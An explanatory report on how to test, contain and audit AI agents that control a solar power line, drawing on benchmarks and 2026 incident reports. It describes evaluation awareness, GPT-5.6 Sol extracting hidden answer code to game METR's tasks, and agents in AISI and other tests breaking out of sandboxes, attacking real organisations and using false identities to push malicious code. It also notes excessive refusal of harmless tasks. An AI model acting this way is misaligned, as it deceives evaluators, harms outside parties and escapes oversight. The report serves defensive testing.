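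In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the controller of a real solar unit and a real disconnection device on a bench, and a computer feeds them the voltages that the simulated line would produce. The simulation must now run in real time, because a pause would distort the response they want to measure. Tests on an ordinary computer can't reproduce the response times, because the small processor in a solar unit may slow down when it is hot or busy.

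Engineers need to know the slowest recovery time as well as the average. If recovery takes 40 seconds on average but 65 seconds in one trial out of 100, the average is within the 60-second limit, but the line is unprotected in that one trial. Language models make timing harder to guarantee. The larger models in Grid-Agent needed more than 16 seconds on average to solve a scenario, which is fast enough for a decision every three and a half minutes. But if the company used such a model for the 5-second check in its recovery sequence, even an average recovery would take 51 of the 60 available seconds. Some control loops leave much less time. *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes Sandia National Laboratories' AI controls for local energy sources, which aim to hold the voltage steady while conditions change from second to second.

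In a supervised field trial, the agent has restricted authority but deals with real weather, customers and staff. The company might first run the agent in shadow mode, in which it proposes limits that nobody applies, and then let it control three units from 10:00 to 16:00 with an engineer at the screen. The engineer can stop a worrying pattern, but the automatic protection still has to catch a single overvoltage. The company also needs to count the engineer's corrections, because a week in which the engineer adjusted five limits should not be recorded as free of problems.

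The earlier stages are still needed once the field trial begins. Two programs may occasionally send limits in the wrong order, and in the field this could appear as one strange voltage that nobody can reproduce. In a simulation, engineers can replay the same sequence until they find the cause. When a later stage exposes a fault, they should add it to the simulated tests and repeat the stages from there.

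### Why the emergency stop must be independent

Once testing moves to real hardware, a command that used to change a number in a simulation can overheat a cable. Testers need a way to cut the power even when the agent's software has failed. As Singh and colleagues point out, a stop command doesn't provide this protection if it waits in the same blocked message queue as the agent's commands.

Suppose a fault makes the agent send 6,000 limits in a burst, and the network delivers 50 messages a second. An engineer presses "stop" on the control-room screen, and the stop command goes to the end of the queue. It arrives two minutes later, which is twice the process safety time. An agent with broad access to the control-room software might also be able to change the settings of a stop function that runs in it.

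On the test bench, a physical switch opens a relay and cuts the power without going through any computer. On the line, each unit can check for a regular signal from the control room and apply its 40% limit when the signal stops, so a broken connection triggers the safe state instead of preventing it. The disconnection device also needs its own voltage sensor to avoid a common-cause failure.

The stop should also be tested. Singh and colleagues recommend sending old and delayed commands, recording how the relay responds and checking that the system doesn't silently regain unsafe authority when it recovers. On the solar line, an old 100% limit might wait in the queue during a stop and take effect as soon as the network returns. The record of each trial should include what triggered the stop, how long the relay took and the unit's final state. The unit should be carrying power during the trial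 so that the relay has current to interrupt.

### Choosing the test cases

The company needs two separate sets of tests. A representative set contains days from the whole year in their natural proportions, so the company can use it to estimate how often unsafe actions will occur. A difficult set contains far more problems than an ordinary year. If the agent fails on 12 of 100 difficult days, engineers should be able to explain each failure, but the result doesn't mean the agent would fail on 12% of ordinary days.

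| Class of test | Example on the solar line | Outcome to require |
|---|---|---|
| Normal days | Ordinary sunshine and demand from each season | Voltage stays within the band and little solar energy goes to waste |
| Rare conditions | A bright public holiday with factories closed; a temporary connection to another substation | The agent copes, or hands over to the fallback program outside its envelope |
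| Sensor faults | One sensor stays at 1.02 all afternoon | The system notices the frozen reading and stops relying on it |
| Delayed or lost messages | Two voltage readings in a row fail to arrive | Units reach the 40% limit in time |
| Wrong network records | The database lists a unit on the wrong side of a switch | The system notices that voltages don't respond as predicted |
| Hostile inputs | False voltage readings; a planted instruction in a maintenance note | The agent stays within its envelope and the log shows the attempt |
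| Conflicting instructions | An operator asks for maximum output while the voltage is near 1.05 | The agent keeps to the voltage limit and reports the conflict |

The table covers most of the conditions that Al-Refai and colleagues associate with robustness, including missing information and delayed observations. They also mention tool failures and errors that build up over long tasks, which matter mainly for LLM agents. A narrow learned controller doesn't read maintenance notes or chat messages, so for it the last two rows cover only false readings and incompatible target values.

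Testers learn most from cases near the point where they expect failures to begin. Recovery on the solar line takes 40 of the available 60 seconds, and each lost reading adds another 10. Two lost readings in a row would use up the 20-second margin, and so would an extra 20-second delay on the communication link. The company would learn more from testing delays of 15, 20 and 25 seconds than from testing delays of one second and one hour.

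*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (US Department of Energy, 2026) describes a similar approach called limit discovery, in which testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. CESER is the department's office for energy security, and its testbed, Stormbreaker, evaluates language models and agents in power systems and other OT. Stormbreaker also supports configuration transfer, in which testers change one component, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. The solar company could use this to find out whether a new prompt or a new tool caused a change in behaviour.

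Testing an agent with wrong network records requires two copies of the network data. The simulator should use the true layout, while the agent receives the version with the mistake. If both use the same database, the simulation contains the same mistake as the agent's map, so the agent's predictions come true and the test misses the fault it was meant to find.

Testers should judge the result by the state of the plant, not by the agent's account of it, and they need a strict definition of success. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, a research system that changes a simulated grid, recalculates the voltages and tries again if any fall outside 0.95 to 1.05. Its evaluation counts complete repairs separately from runs that only reduced the number of violations. For the solar company, an action that cuts the number of houses with an overvoltage from five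 to two should count as a failure, even though it is an improvement.

Tests of hostile messages need to last more than one exchange, because an attacker can adapt to what the agent does. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, set in a simulated nuclear control room. Five LLM agents run the plant as a team, with roles such as reactor operator and independent safety adviser, while an attacker sends messages in sessions of up to ten turns. The simulation runs in a software container without internet access. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, so the main score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the agents wrote.

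The researchers replayed the same recorded attacks against four language models. All four sometimes lost a safety function, but mostly in different sessions, and some safeguards that protected one model made another more vulnerable. The solar company should therefore repeat its hostile tests whenever it changes the model, and test each safeguard with the model it is meant to protect. Good results against recorded attacks still don't show how the agent would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. The simulated plant is also simplified and text-based, so the success rates are not estimates for a real control room.

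Testing every combination takes a lot of computing time. If the difficult set has seven factors with four settings each, there are 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations. At 10 seconds per decision, a simulated day of 200 decisions takes 33 minutes, so one computer would need just over a year to run one day for each combination. A hundred computers would need about four days, or about 38 if each day were repeated ten times for an LLM agent. The company can cover every pair of settings with about two dozen well-chosen days, but it would miss some faults that occur only when three conditions are present at once.

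Even a huge set of combinations includes only the factors somebody thought of. Singh and colleagues warn that a driving simulation can vary the weather extensively and still leave out a hidden pedestrian who appears just as the brakes respond late. The company should look for missing factors in its hazard analysis and in records of past faults. It should also withhold some test days from the developers who adjust the agent, because they can tune it to the cases they see.

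### Records that make a run repeatable

If the agent fails on simulated day 83, an engineer who was not there should be able to run day 83 again. Singh and colleagues group the necessary records into six classes, which on the solar line would contain:

- **Scenario:** the weather, demand and starting voltages, together with the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix a simulation's random choices.
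- **Platform:** the versions and settings of the simulator, the agent, the gate and any device firmware.
- **Execution:** everything the agent read, proposed and did, with times, and every intervention by a person.
- **Ground truth:** the true voltages that testers used to decide whether each action was safe.
- **Perturbation:** the exact fault, delay or attack, and when it started.
- **Governance:** who approved the test, what it was meant to show and what the company decided afterwards.

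Each class of record prevents a particular mistake. Without the platform record, a faster computer can make an unchanged agent look better. The perturbation record is needed to tell whether the agent resisted a strong attack or a weak one. Lee and colleagues write every event to a log that programs can add to but not edit, and store checksums of the files. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a later change to the file produces a different code.

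For an LLM agent, the platform record should also include the exact model version, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the randomness setting. Even with the same inputs and settings, a repeated run may produce a different action. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may change or withdraw it. Reviewers could then still examine the old run using the stored replies, but they could no longer repeat it.

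The practical solution is to keep the case and the scoring the same, run the agent several times and report how often it passes. A few runs prove little, because an agent that passes all ten runs of a case could still have a true failure rate as high as 26% on that case, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26).

### What agents have achieved on simulated grids

Published benchmarks can help a company choose which models to test, but the company needs to look closely at what each score measures. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find dangerous combinations of failures in a standard model of a transmission grid. The model has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could run an exact check on only 80 pairs and then had to list up to 20 that it judged would cause the worst overloads. A hidden program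 scored the list against its own calculations for all 1,035 pairs.

The researchers compared four LLM agents against simple rules on eight versions of the grid. The table shows how many of the 20 worst pairs, on average, each method both checked and reported.

| Method | How it chose pairs to check | Worst pairs reported, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading rule | Lines that already carry heavy loads | 10.4 |
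| GPT-5.5 | LLM agent | 6.0 |
| Mixed rule | A combination of three simple rules | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | LLM agent | 1.6 |
| Random choice | By chance | 1.6 |
| Command-R | LLM agent | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | LLM agent | 0.3 |

A rule that an engineer could write in an afternoon did better than every language model tested, though newer models may well do better. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between versions of the grid, and its score would have been hard to interpret without the rule for comparison. The solar company should likewise compare its agent with a simple alternative, such as a fixed output limit for each hour of the day.

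The logs show the causes of some failures. Command-R checked 2.6 of the worst pairs on average, but submitted a list for only one of the eight grid versions. None of the LLM agents used the available tool for reducing the overloads. Mylonas and colleagues used a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, so even a perfect score would give no information about overvoltage on a solar line.

In a related benchmark, language models did much better at a narrower repair job. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a computer model of a solar plant whose voltage control reacted far too strongly. The plant model failed all eight tests in a standard set, and after a brief dip in grid voltage the simulated plant stopped feeding in power for about 19 seconds. The agent could change only four control settings and had five attempts.

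Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten of their runs, usually at the first attempt, by cutting the settings to about a tenth of their original values. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine runs. Ten runs are too few to distinguish these models reliably. The scoring method is more useful to an operator than these results. It gives no credit to an agent that passes the tests by changing a locked setting. The solar company could use the same method to check whether its agent stays within the operating envelope while solving a problem.

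In the benchmark's second task, agents had to rank ten short circuits by severity, simulate three of them and test possible countermeasures. A run counted as a success when the agent completed the steps without breaking the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in seven and the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in none. Zhang and colleagues scored the accuracy of the ranking separately, so the 100% success rate doesn't mean that the top two models always identified the most dangerous faults.

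Narrow learned controllers have a longer history of public tests. Before 2025, researchers used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, to hold a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Contestants' programs, many of which used reinforcement learning, had to keep a simulated transmission grid running by switching lines, rearranging connections in substations and adjusting generators. One 2020 competition added an opponent that disconnected lines during the run. The competitions tested control over long sequences of decisions, but only at the simulation stage, so they provide no evidence about real devices or communication links.

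### Testbeds with real equipment or outside testers

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant for security research at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It has real industrial controllers and instruments, so researchers can follow an attack from a false message to its effect on the water. They often use it to test detectors, programs that raise an alarm when readings look suspicious.

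Singh and colleagues accept such a test as evidence of how a detector behaves on that plant against the attacks in the experiment, but not as evidence that it would protect another waterworks, where the layout and an attacker's points of entry may differ. WADI, a second water testbed, has a different process from SWaT, for example. Operators can use results from SWaT to select a promising detector, but they still have to test it with their own plant model and controllers.

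Operators without a laboratory may be able to use an outside one. Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, which the US Department of Energy (2026) introduced in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*. Utilities and suppliers can upload a model to Mjölnir and attack the model to measure how easily it misbehaves or reveals confidential data. *TAIGR* describes AMARANTH, a project in which Idaho National Laboratory and industry partners study the safety and resilience of AI for the power grid. The department's two announcements describe what its testbeds can do but include no test results. An operator considering one should ask whether it can load the operator's own network model and fault cases, because a standard scenario would leave out the connections and sensor positions that make the operator's line difficult to control.

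## Why a system that passed its tests may still be unsafe

The solar company's agent and gate could complete 30,000 simulated decisions without an unsafe action and still cause an overvoltage on the first bright holiday in May. This may be bad luck, because a clean test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. But a test can also mislead for four reasons that running it longer would not fix.

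| Cause | How it might show on the solar line | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the plant is wrong | Measured voltages differ from simulated ones, mostly on difficult afternoons | Narrow learned controllers and LLM agents |
| The agent recognises the test | It proposes more cautious limits in simulation than on live data | LLM agents |
| The agent satisfies the scorer instead of the task | The score improves but customers' voltages do not | Narrow learned controllers and LLM agents |
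| The test environment leaks | Test traffic appears outside the test network | Mainly LLM agents with general tools |

### Errors in the model of the plant

Timing is a common weakness of simulators. Singh and colleagues warn that a simulation that advances in fixed steps can hide missed deadlines, and that average delays hide stale sensor readings. On the solar line, the sensors report every 10 seconds and the communication link takes 5 seconds to deliver each reading, so a reading is 5 seconds old when it reaches the agent and 15 seconds old just before the next one replaces it. If the sun comes out and the voltage rises by 0.001 per second, the agent may be acting on a reading of 1.04 when the true voltage is 1.055. A simulator that gives the agent the current voltage would not produce this error.

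Simulated equipment also tends to follow commands more exactly than real equipment does. Suppose the software in an older solar unit ignores any new output limit that differs from the previous command by less than 5 percentage points. An agent that lowers the limit 3 points at a time would bring the simulated voltage down smoothly but have no effect on the real unit.

Rare events are harder to check, because the company has few real examples to compare with the simulated ones. Suppose the simulator draws each day's sunshine and demand separately. If 1 day in 20 is very bright and 1 in 50 has very low demand, the two coincide on average once in 1,000 simulated days. On the real line, they might coincide on two spring holidays every year, more than five times as often.

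Some sandboxes use a language model to simulate the environment. According to *TwinGridShield* (2026), this can expose risky behaviour but doesn't replace a power-flow calculation. An agent can send a correctly formatted command to open a line without detecting that this cuts off part of the network, and a language model simulating the grid could also fail to detect it.

The company can reduce these errors by measuring the part of the system that its claim depends on. Technicians could send the same ten limits to a real unit and to its model, then compare how quickly and how far each responds. Singh and colleagues also describe SIMPLER, a method that runs robot controllers on matching real and simulated tasks and checks whether the controllers rank in the same order on both. If one controller does better in the solar company's simulator but another does better in the field trial, the company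 shouldn't use the simulator to choose between them.

The tests should also include errors that mislead both the agent and its gate. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews earlier work on grid and nuclear agents, including Grid-Agent and NRT-Bench, and finds none that corrupts the evidence both the agent and its gate rely on. On the solar line, testers who give the agent a wrong network record should therefore give the gate the same record.

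### The weakest-link rule

A company may have excellent evidence on some points and almost none on others. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. They list fifteen kinds of evidence, such as timing, network realism and transfer to the real site, and grade each as absent, weak, moderate or strong. If D is the deployment claim, Rel(D) the kinds of evidence it needs and e(d) the grade of each kind, the highest grade the claim can have is

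L(D) = the minimum of e(d) over all d in Rel(D)

If nobody knows how good a piece of evidence is, it counts as absent.

In one example, a program detects attacks on the SWaT water treatment testbed, and a waterworks elsewhere concludes that the program would protect its own plant.

| Evidence | Claim: the program detects the recorded attacks on SWaT | Claim: the program protects another water plant |
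|---|---|---|
| Observability of the process | Strong | Strong |
| Containment of the attacks | Strong | Strong |
| Network realism | Strong | Strong |
| Match with likely attacks on the other plant | Not needed | Weak |
| Transfer to the other plant | Not needed | Weak |
| Highest grade for the claim | Strong, if the remaining records are also strong | Weak |

To support the broader claim, the waterworks would have to improve both weak grades. If it tested the program against realistic attacks but still only on SWaT, the claim would remain weak, because its own plant has different pipes, pumps and normal readings.

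The solar company can use the same rule to decide where to spend its money. If its simulation records are strong but its evidence on response times is weak, increasing the number of simulated decisions from 30,000 to 3 million would leave the claim weak, and a few days of bench tests of response times would help more.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has limits. The grades are expert judgements, and the result isn't a probability of safety. Even strong grades throughout don't prove that a system is safe, because faults can interact. A company could also cheat by leaving an inconvenient kind of evidence off the list, so Singh and colleagues require the list to follow from the hazards and threats, which the solar company has already written down.

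### Whether the agent recognises the test

A language model may work out that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, the test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in service. On the solar line, the clues could be as simple as houses named TEST_01 to TEST_40, readings without noise or three sensor failures in one morning.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. The models' AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and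 perfect recognition gives 1. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

These figures describe what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues don't measure whether a model considers, unprompted, that it might be in a test, or whether this changes its behavior. The choice of material also matters, since 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts depended on which model wrote them.

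The measurement closest to physical control comes from a simulated robot arm. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction leads to harm, such as putting a Salmonella culture in a fridge meant for reagents. Each task took six forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of the arm, and the study covered 11,480 episodes.

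Where Alt could read a model's reasoning on the hazardous tasks, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of the episodes that called for a single answer and in 6% of those with step-by-step control. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. At those rates, a test that aroused suspicion in a fifth of its episodes would measure an unsafe rate of 36%, and one that always aroused suspicion would measure 24%, compared with 39% if the model never suspected a test. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, however, because an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

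Switching from chat to the simulated arm made a much bigger difference. Across all six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% to 47%, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. Eleven tasks are too few for precise comparisons, but the result is a good reason for the solar company to reject a chat safety score as evidence of how safely a model controls equipment.

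Findings differ on how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, which found that recognising a test and behaving differently in it were only weakly related. A model that scores well on EvalDetectBench might therefore behave the same in tests and in deployment.

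Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour worse. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced one of the 2026 incidents described below, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that its task was an artificial test of its abilities. It then tried solutions outside the permitted scope.

Reading what a model writes isn't enough to rule out that it has detected the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from real ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model referred to being tested so often.

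None of these studies used a grid, water or plant task, so the size of the effect on the solar line is unknown. A narrow learned controller cannot recognize a test. It may still respond differently to simulated data, for instance because the readings are too smooth, but the cause is then an error in the plant model.

The company can make a test harder to recognise by using real names and noisy readings, and by scattering the difficult cases among ordinary days. After early versions of the benchmark aroused suspicion, Alt similarly put one or two ordinary tasks before each hazardous one.

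The company can also compare the agent's proposals in simulation with those in shadow mode. In simulation, the agent makes 1 unsafe proposal in 1,000 decisions. Over 50 days of shadow mode, or 10,000 decisions, that rate would produce about 10 unsafe proposals, and double the rate would produce about 20. If decisions are independent, the probability of 16 or more is less than 5% at the simulation rate and 84% at double that rate. Unusual weather or a wrong line model could also cause a high count, so engineers should replay the same 50 days in the simulator before attributing the increase to the agent's awareness of being tested.

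### When the agent satisfies the scorer

An agent may find a way to score well on a test without doing the task, because the test rewards whatever its scoring program counts. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

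METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
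|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed.

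The solar company could face the same choice. Suppose an early version of the agent has a tool for marking sensors as faulty, and the scoring program ignores marked sensors. In 12 of 30,000 simulated decisions, the agent marks a sensor that was correctly reporting an overvoltage. If testers count these as failures, the agent's failure rate is four times the permitted rate. If they accept the program's score, the test shows no failures. If they discard the 12 decisions, 29,988 clean ones remain, more than the 29,956 the company needs, and the agent passes because testers removed the decisions it got wrong. The company should therefore decide how to score such cases when it sets the pass mark.

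A narrow controller needs no understanding to exploit a flawed score. If reinforcement learning penalises overvoltages only at the sensors, training may favour limits that shift the overvoltage to a house between two sensors. Scoring the true voltage at every house remedies this.

A score that counts only unsafe actions has the opposite flaw, because an agent that keeps every unit at 40% would get a perfect score while wasting most of the sunshine. Alt checked for excessive caution by including harmless versions of each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was among the safest models in the study, but it left 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when it controlled the arm, partly because of faults in the simulation. The solar company should report wasted energy next to the number of unsafe actions.

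Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions that make cheating more likely: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agent has many tools, and the score ignores harm to others. The article also cites METR research in which telling a model not to cheat had a negligible effect.

Restrictions work better when the agent cannot change them. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) describes agents that got around an experimental restriction while working, apparently without trying to raise their scores. The experiment at first showed a statistically significant effect, which disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction outside the agents' reach. On the solar line, the scoring program, the logs and the true voltages should be on a computer that the agent cannot access.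 Engineers should also read a sample of failed runs, because the same study found that faults in the testing software can look like faults in the model.

### The containment incidents of 2026

In 2026, several tests of AI agents affected organisations that were not involved in the tests. Most were cybersecurity tests, in which agents try to break into simulated networks.

| Whose models | Date | Consequence | General cause |
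|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosed July 2026 | Agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Agents got past the controls meant to isolate them |
| Anthropic | Disclosed July 2026 | Agents gained unauthorised access to real organisations in three incidents | Configuration errors left routes to the internet open |
| Meta | Reported August 2026 | Extent of the damage not public | A contractor's simulated networks had a connection to the real internet |
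| Anthropic and OpenAI, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations; no known harm | Testers allowed internet access without live monitoring |
| Google, in tests by Trajectory Labs | From 20 October 2026 | Attempted break-ins at the research organisation Epoch AI; tests suspended on 2 November | An impossible task, orders never to give up and network blocks that agents bypassed |

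TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, written by a manager at a security company, separates tests in which agents broke through the isolation from tests in which the isolation was never complete. In some of the tests with incomplete isolation, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. This combination is dangerous because a model that treats its environment as simulated has less reason to limit its actions.

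The incidents may share causes. Centers (2026) reports in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that one contractor, Irregular, had built the faulty networks and was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One mistake by a shared contractor can therefore undermine tests that appear independent.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. Agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

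AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. Some instructions also contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions, and AISI can't yet say to what extent they believed the situation was fictional.

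The 10 runs are also a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The runs were not independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used, and restarting the test machines did not remove it.

The Google case is less certain because Epoch AI has not independently confirmed that the agents involved ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Niewinny asystent?*, an article on the Polish news site GeekWeek, reports that Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. About 40 agents then began to probe Epoch AI's live website. In three hours, they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch AI's staff had set up. The model's built-in safeguards were active, so disabled filters do not explain the behavior.

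### Sandboxes connected to a live plant

A solar company has good reason to connect its sandbox to the real line, because shadow mode and a digital twin (a model that engineers keep up to date with data from the plant) both need live voltages. The 2026 incidents suggest that the company should treat every such connection as a possible way for the agent to get out of the sandbox, regardless of the agent's instructions.

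Live readings can enter the test network through a one-way gateway, a device that physically passes data in only one direction, so the agent's proposals stay inside. If the language model runs on a supplier's servers, the agent also needs an outgoing connection. The company can restrict this connection to the supplier's address, or avoid it by running the model on its own computers.

Fast detection and response matter more at a plant than in AISI's test. In the test, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The solar line has a process safety time of 60 seconds, so the company needs monitoring that blocks forbidden traffic automatically. The company also can't rely on a careful outsider to intervene. The software maintainer had time to read the malicious code, but a solar unit applies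 a new limit without human approval.

Test cases must allow the agent to give up. If the voltage arriving from the substation is already 1.06, there may be no set of output limits that brings the line back into the band. An agent ordered to clear every violation no matter what then has a reason to look for other equipment it could control. The company should accept as correct a report that no safe solution exists, followed by a switch to the 40% limit. AISI has likewise decided to check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, and to limit in advance what an agent could do if it exceeded its authority.

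The lessons of these incidents don't apply directly to narrow learned controllers. The agents involved could run programs, use networks and plan over many steps, and their testers had often asked them to break into something. K-water's dosing controller only turns water measurements into a chemical dose, so it can't search for a password or write to a stranger. An LLM agent whose only tool sets output limits falls in between, provided the surrounding software enforces that restriction.

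Configuration errors can affect any autonomous system. If an engineer copies the dosing controller into a test environment and leaves the real pump's address in its settings, a simulated storm will change the dose in real drinking water. A waterworks with a narrow controller can worry less about it escaping the test environment, but still has to separate the test system from the pumps.

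## Runtime auditing compared with review after the event

Some faults get past every test and appear only once the agent controls real solar units. The company needs runtime auditing to catch these faults while the line is running, in time to bring the voltage down. Because runtime checks have to finish in seconds, they can't work out why a fault occurred, so the company also needs post-hoc review, which can take months.

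| | Runtime auditing | Post-hoc review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within 60 seconds for an overvoltage on the solar line | Days to months |
| Data | Readings that arrive in time, some of them stale or wrong | The complete record, other companies' logs, interviews and new simulations |
| Authority to act | Sends units to the 40% limit at once, under rules the company set in advance | Cannot change the event, but can lead to repairs, retraining or withdrawal of the agent |
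| Questions it can answer | Is the voltage within the band? Did the unit apply the limit? Are the predictions still accurate? | What caused the fault? Do other lines have it? Who should have prevented it? |

The auditability principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions both during its work and afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that this is necessary even when dangerous actions are blocked in advance, because somebody still has to answer for what the system did. In the same paper, software that checked each action before execution added less than 10 milliseconds and also produced tamper-evident records. The solar company can therefore use one set of records for both runtime auditing and review after the event.

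### What to record

The company should store one record for each decision so that engineers can investigate, for example, why the voltage at house 31 went too high shortly after 13:04.

| Item | Entry for the decision at 13:04 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Voltage of 1.048 at house 31, measured 15 seconds earlier | Whether the agent acted on old or false readings |
| Plant state | Switch positions, sunshine, limits in force at every unit | Whether the line was inside the operating envelope |
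| Versions | Model, instructions, gate rules | Which system made the decision |
| Proposed action | Unit 12 to 70% | What the agent wanted |
| Gate decision | Approved, with a predicted voltage of 1.041 | Whether the gate made the same mistake |
| Executed action | Unit 12 still at 100% | Whether the command took effect |
| Identity | The agent's own account | Whether the agent or a person sent the command |
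| Intervention | None | Whether an operator changed the outcome |

In this case, the agent and the gate both chose correctly, but the command never reached the unit. A log of only proposed actions would not have shown the fault, and the engineers might have wasted weeks adjusting the agent.

CISA advises operators to give the AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates why with a hypothetical agent that emails documents for a firm. The firm's mail gateway records four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. A person might have used the same account, so an auditor can't tell who sent the fourth. Similarly, if the solar agent logged in as the duty engineer, reviewers couldn't tell which of them had set a dangerous limit.

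In another part of Zhao's case, a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. The click shows only that somebody used the window. If the solar company requires an engineer's approval, a separate system should record what the engineer approved, such as 70% for unit 12 until 13:10.

For an LLM agent, the Singapore Consensus adds to the record the agent's tool calls, their parameters, and its written reasoning, including plans it rejected. Storage is rarely an obstacle. At 100 kilobytes per record, a year of 73,000 decisions takes 7.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

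### How a chain of hashes exposes later changes

After an accident, an employee or an intruder might want to edit the log. A chain of hashes makes such edits visible. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, calculates each record's hash from its contents, its sequence number and the hash of the record before it. With a common hash function called SHA-256, the hash of record 101 is

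H₁₀₁ = SHA-256(H₁₀₀, 101, contents of record 101)

Suppose someone changes the executed limit in record 101 from 100% to 70%. The record then no longer matches its hash, H₁₀₁. If they also replace H₁₀₁, record 102 no longer matches its own hash, which depends on the old H₁₀₁. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash, which someone with full control of the database can do.

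The remedy is to regularly store the latest hash where the company's staff can't change it. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that allows additions but not edits, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) extends a similar method that records hashes on a blockchain at intervals. If the solar company deposits its latest hash with an outside party every hour, nobody can secretly rewrite more than the last hour of records, or about 17 decisions.

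Voltage and demand readings can reveal when people are at home, so the company may have to delete them after a time. In *aiAuthZ*, the record's hash covers a digest of the sensitive data rather than the data themselves, so the company could erase the readings and still verify the chain.

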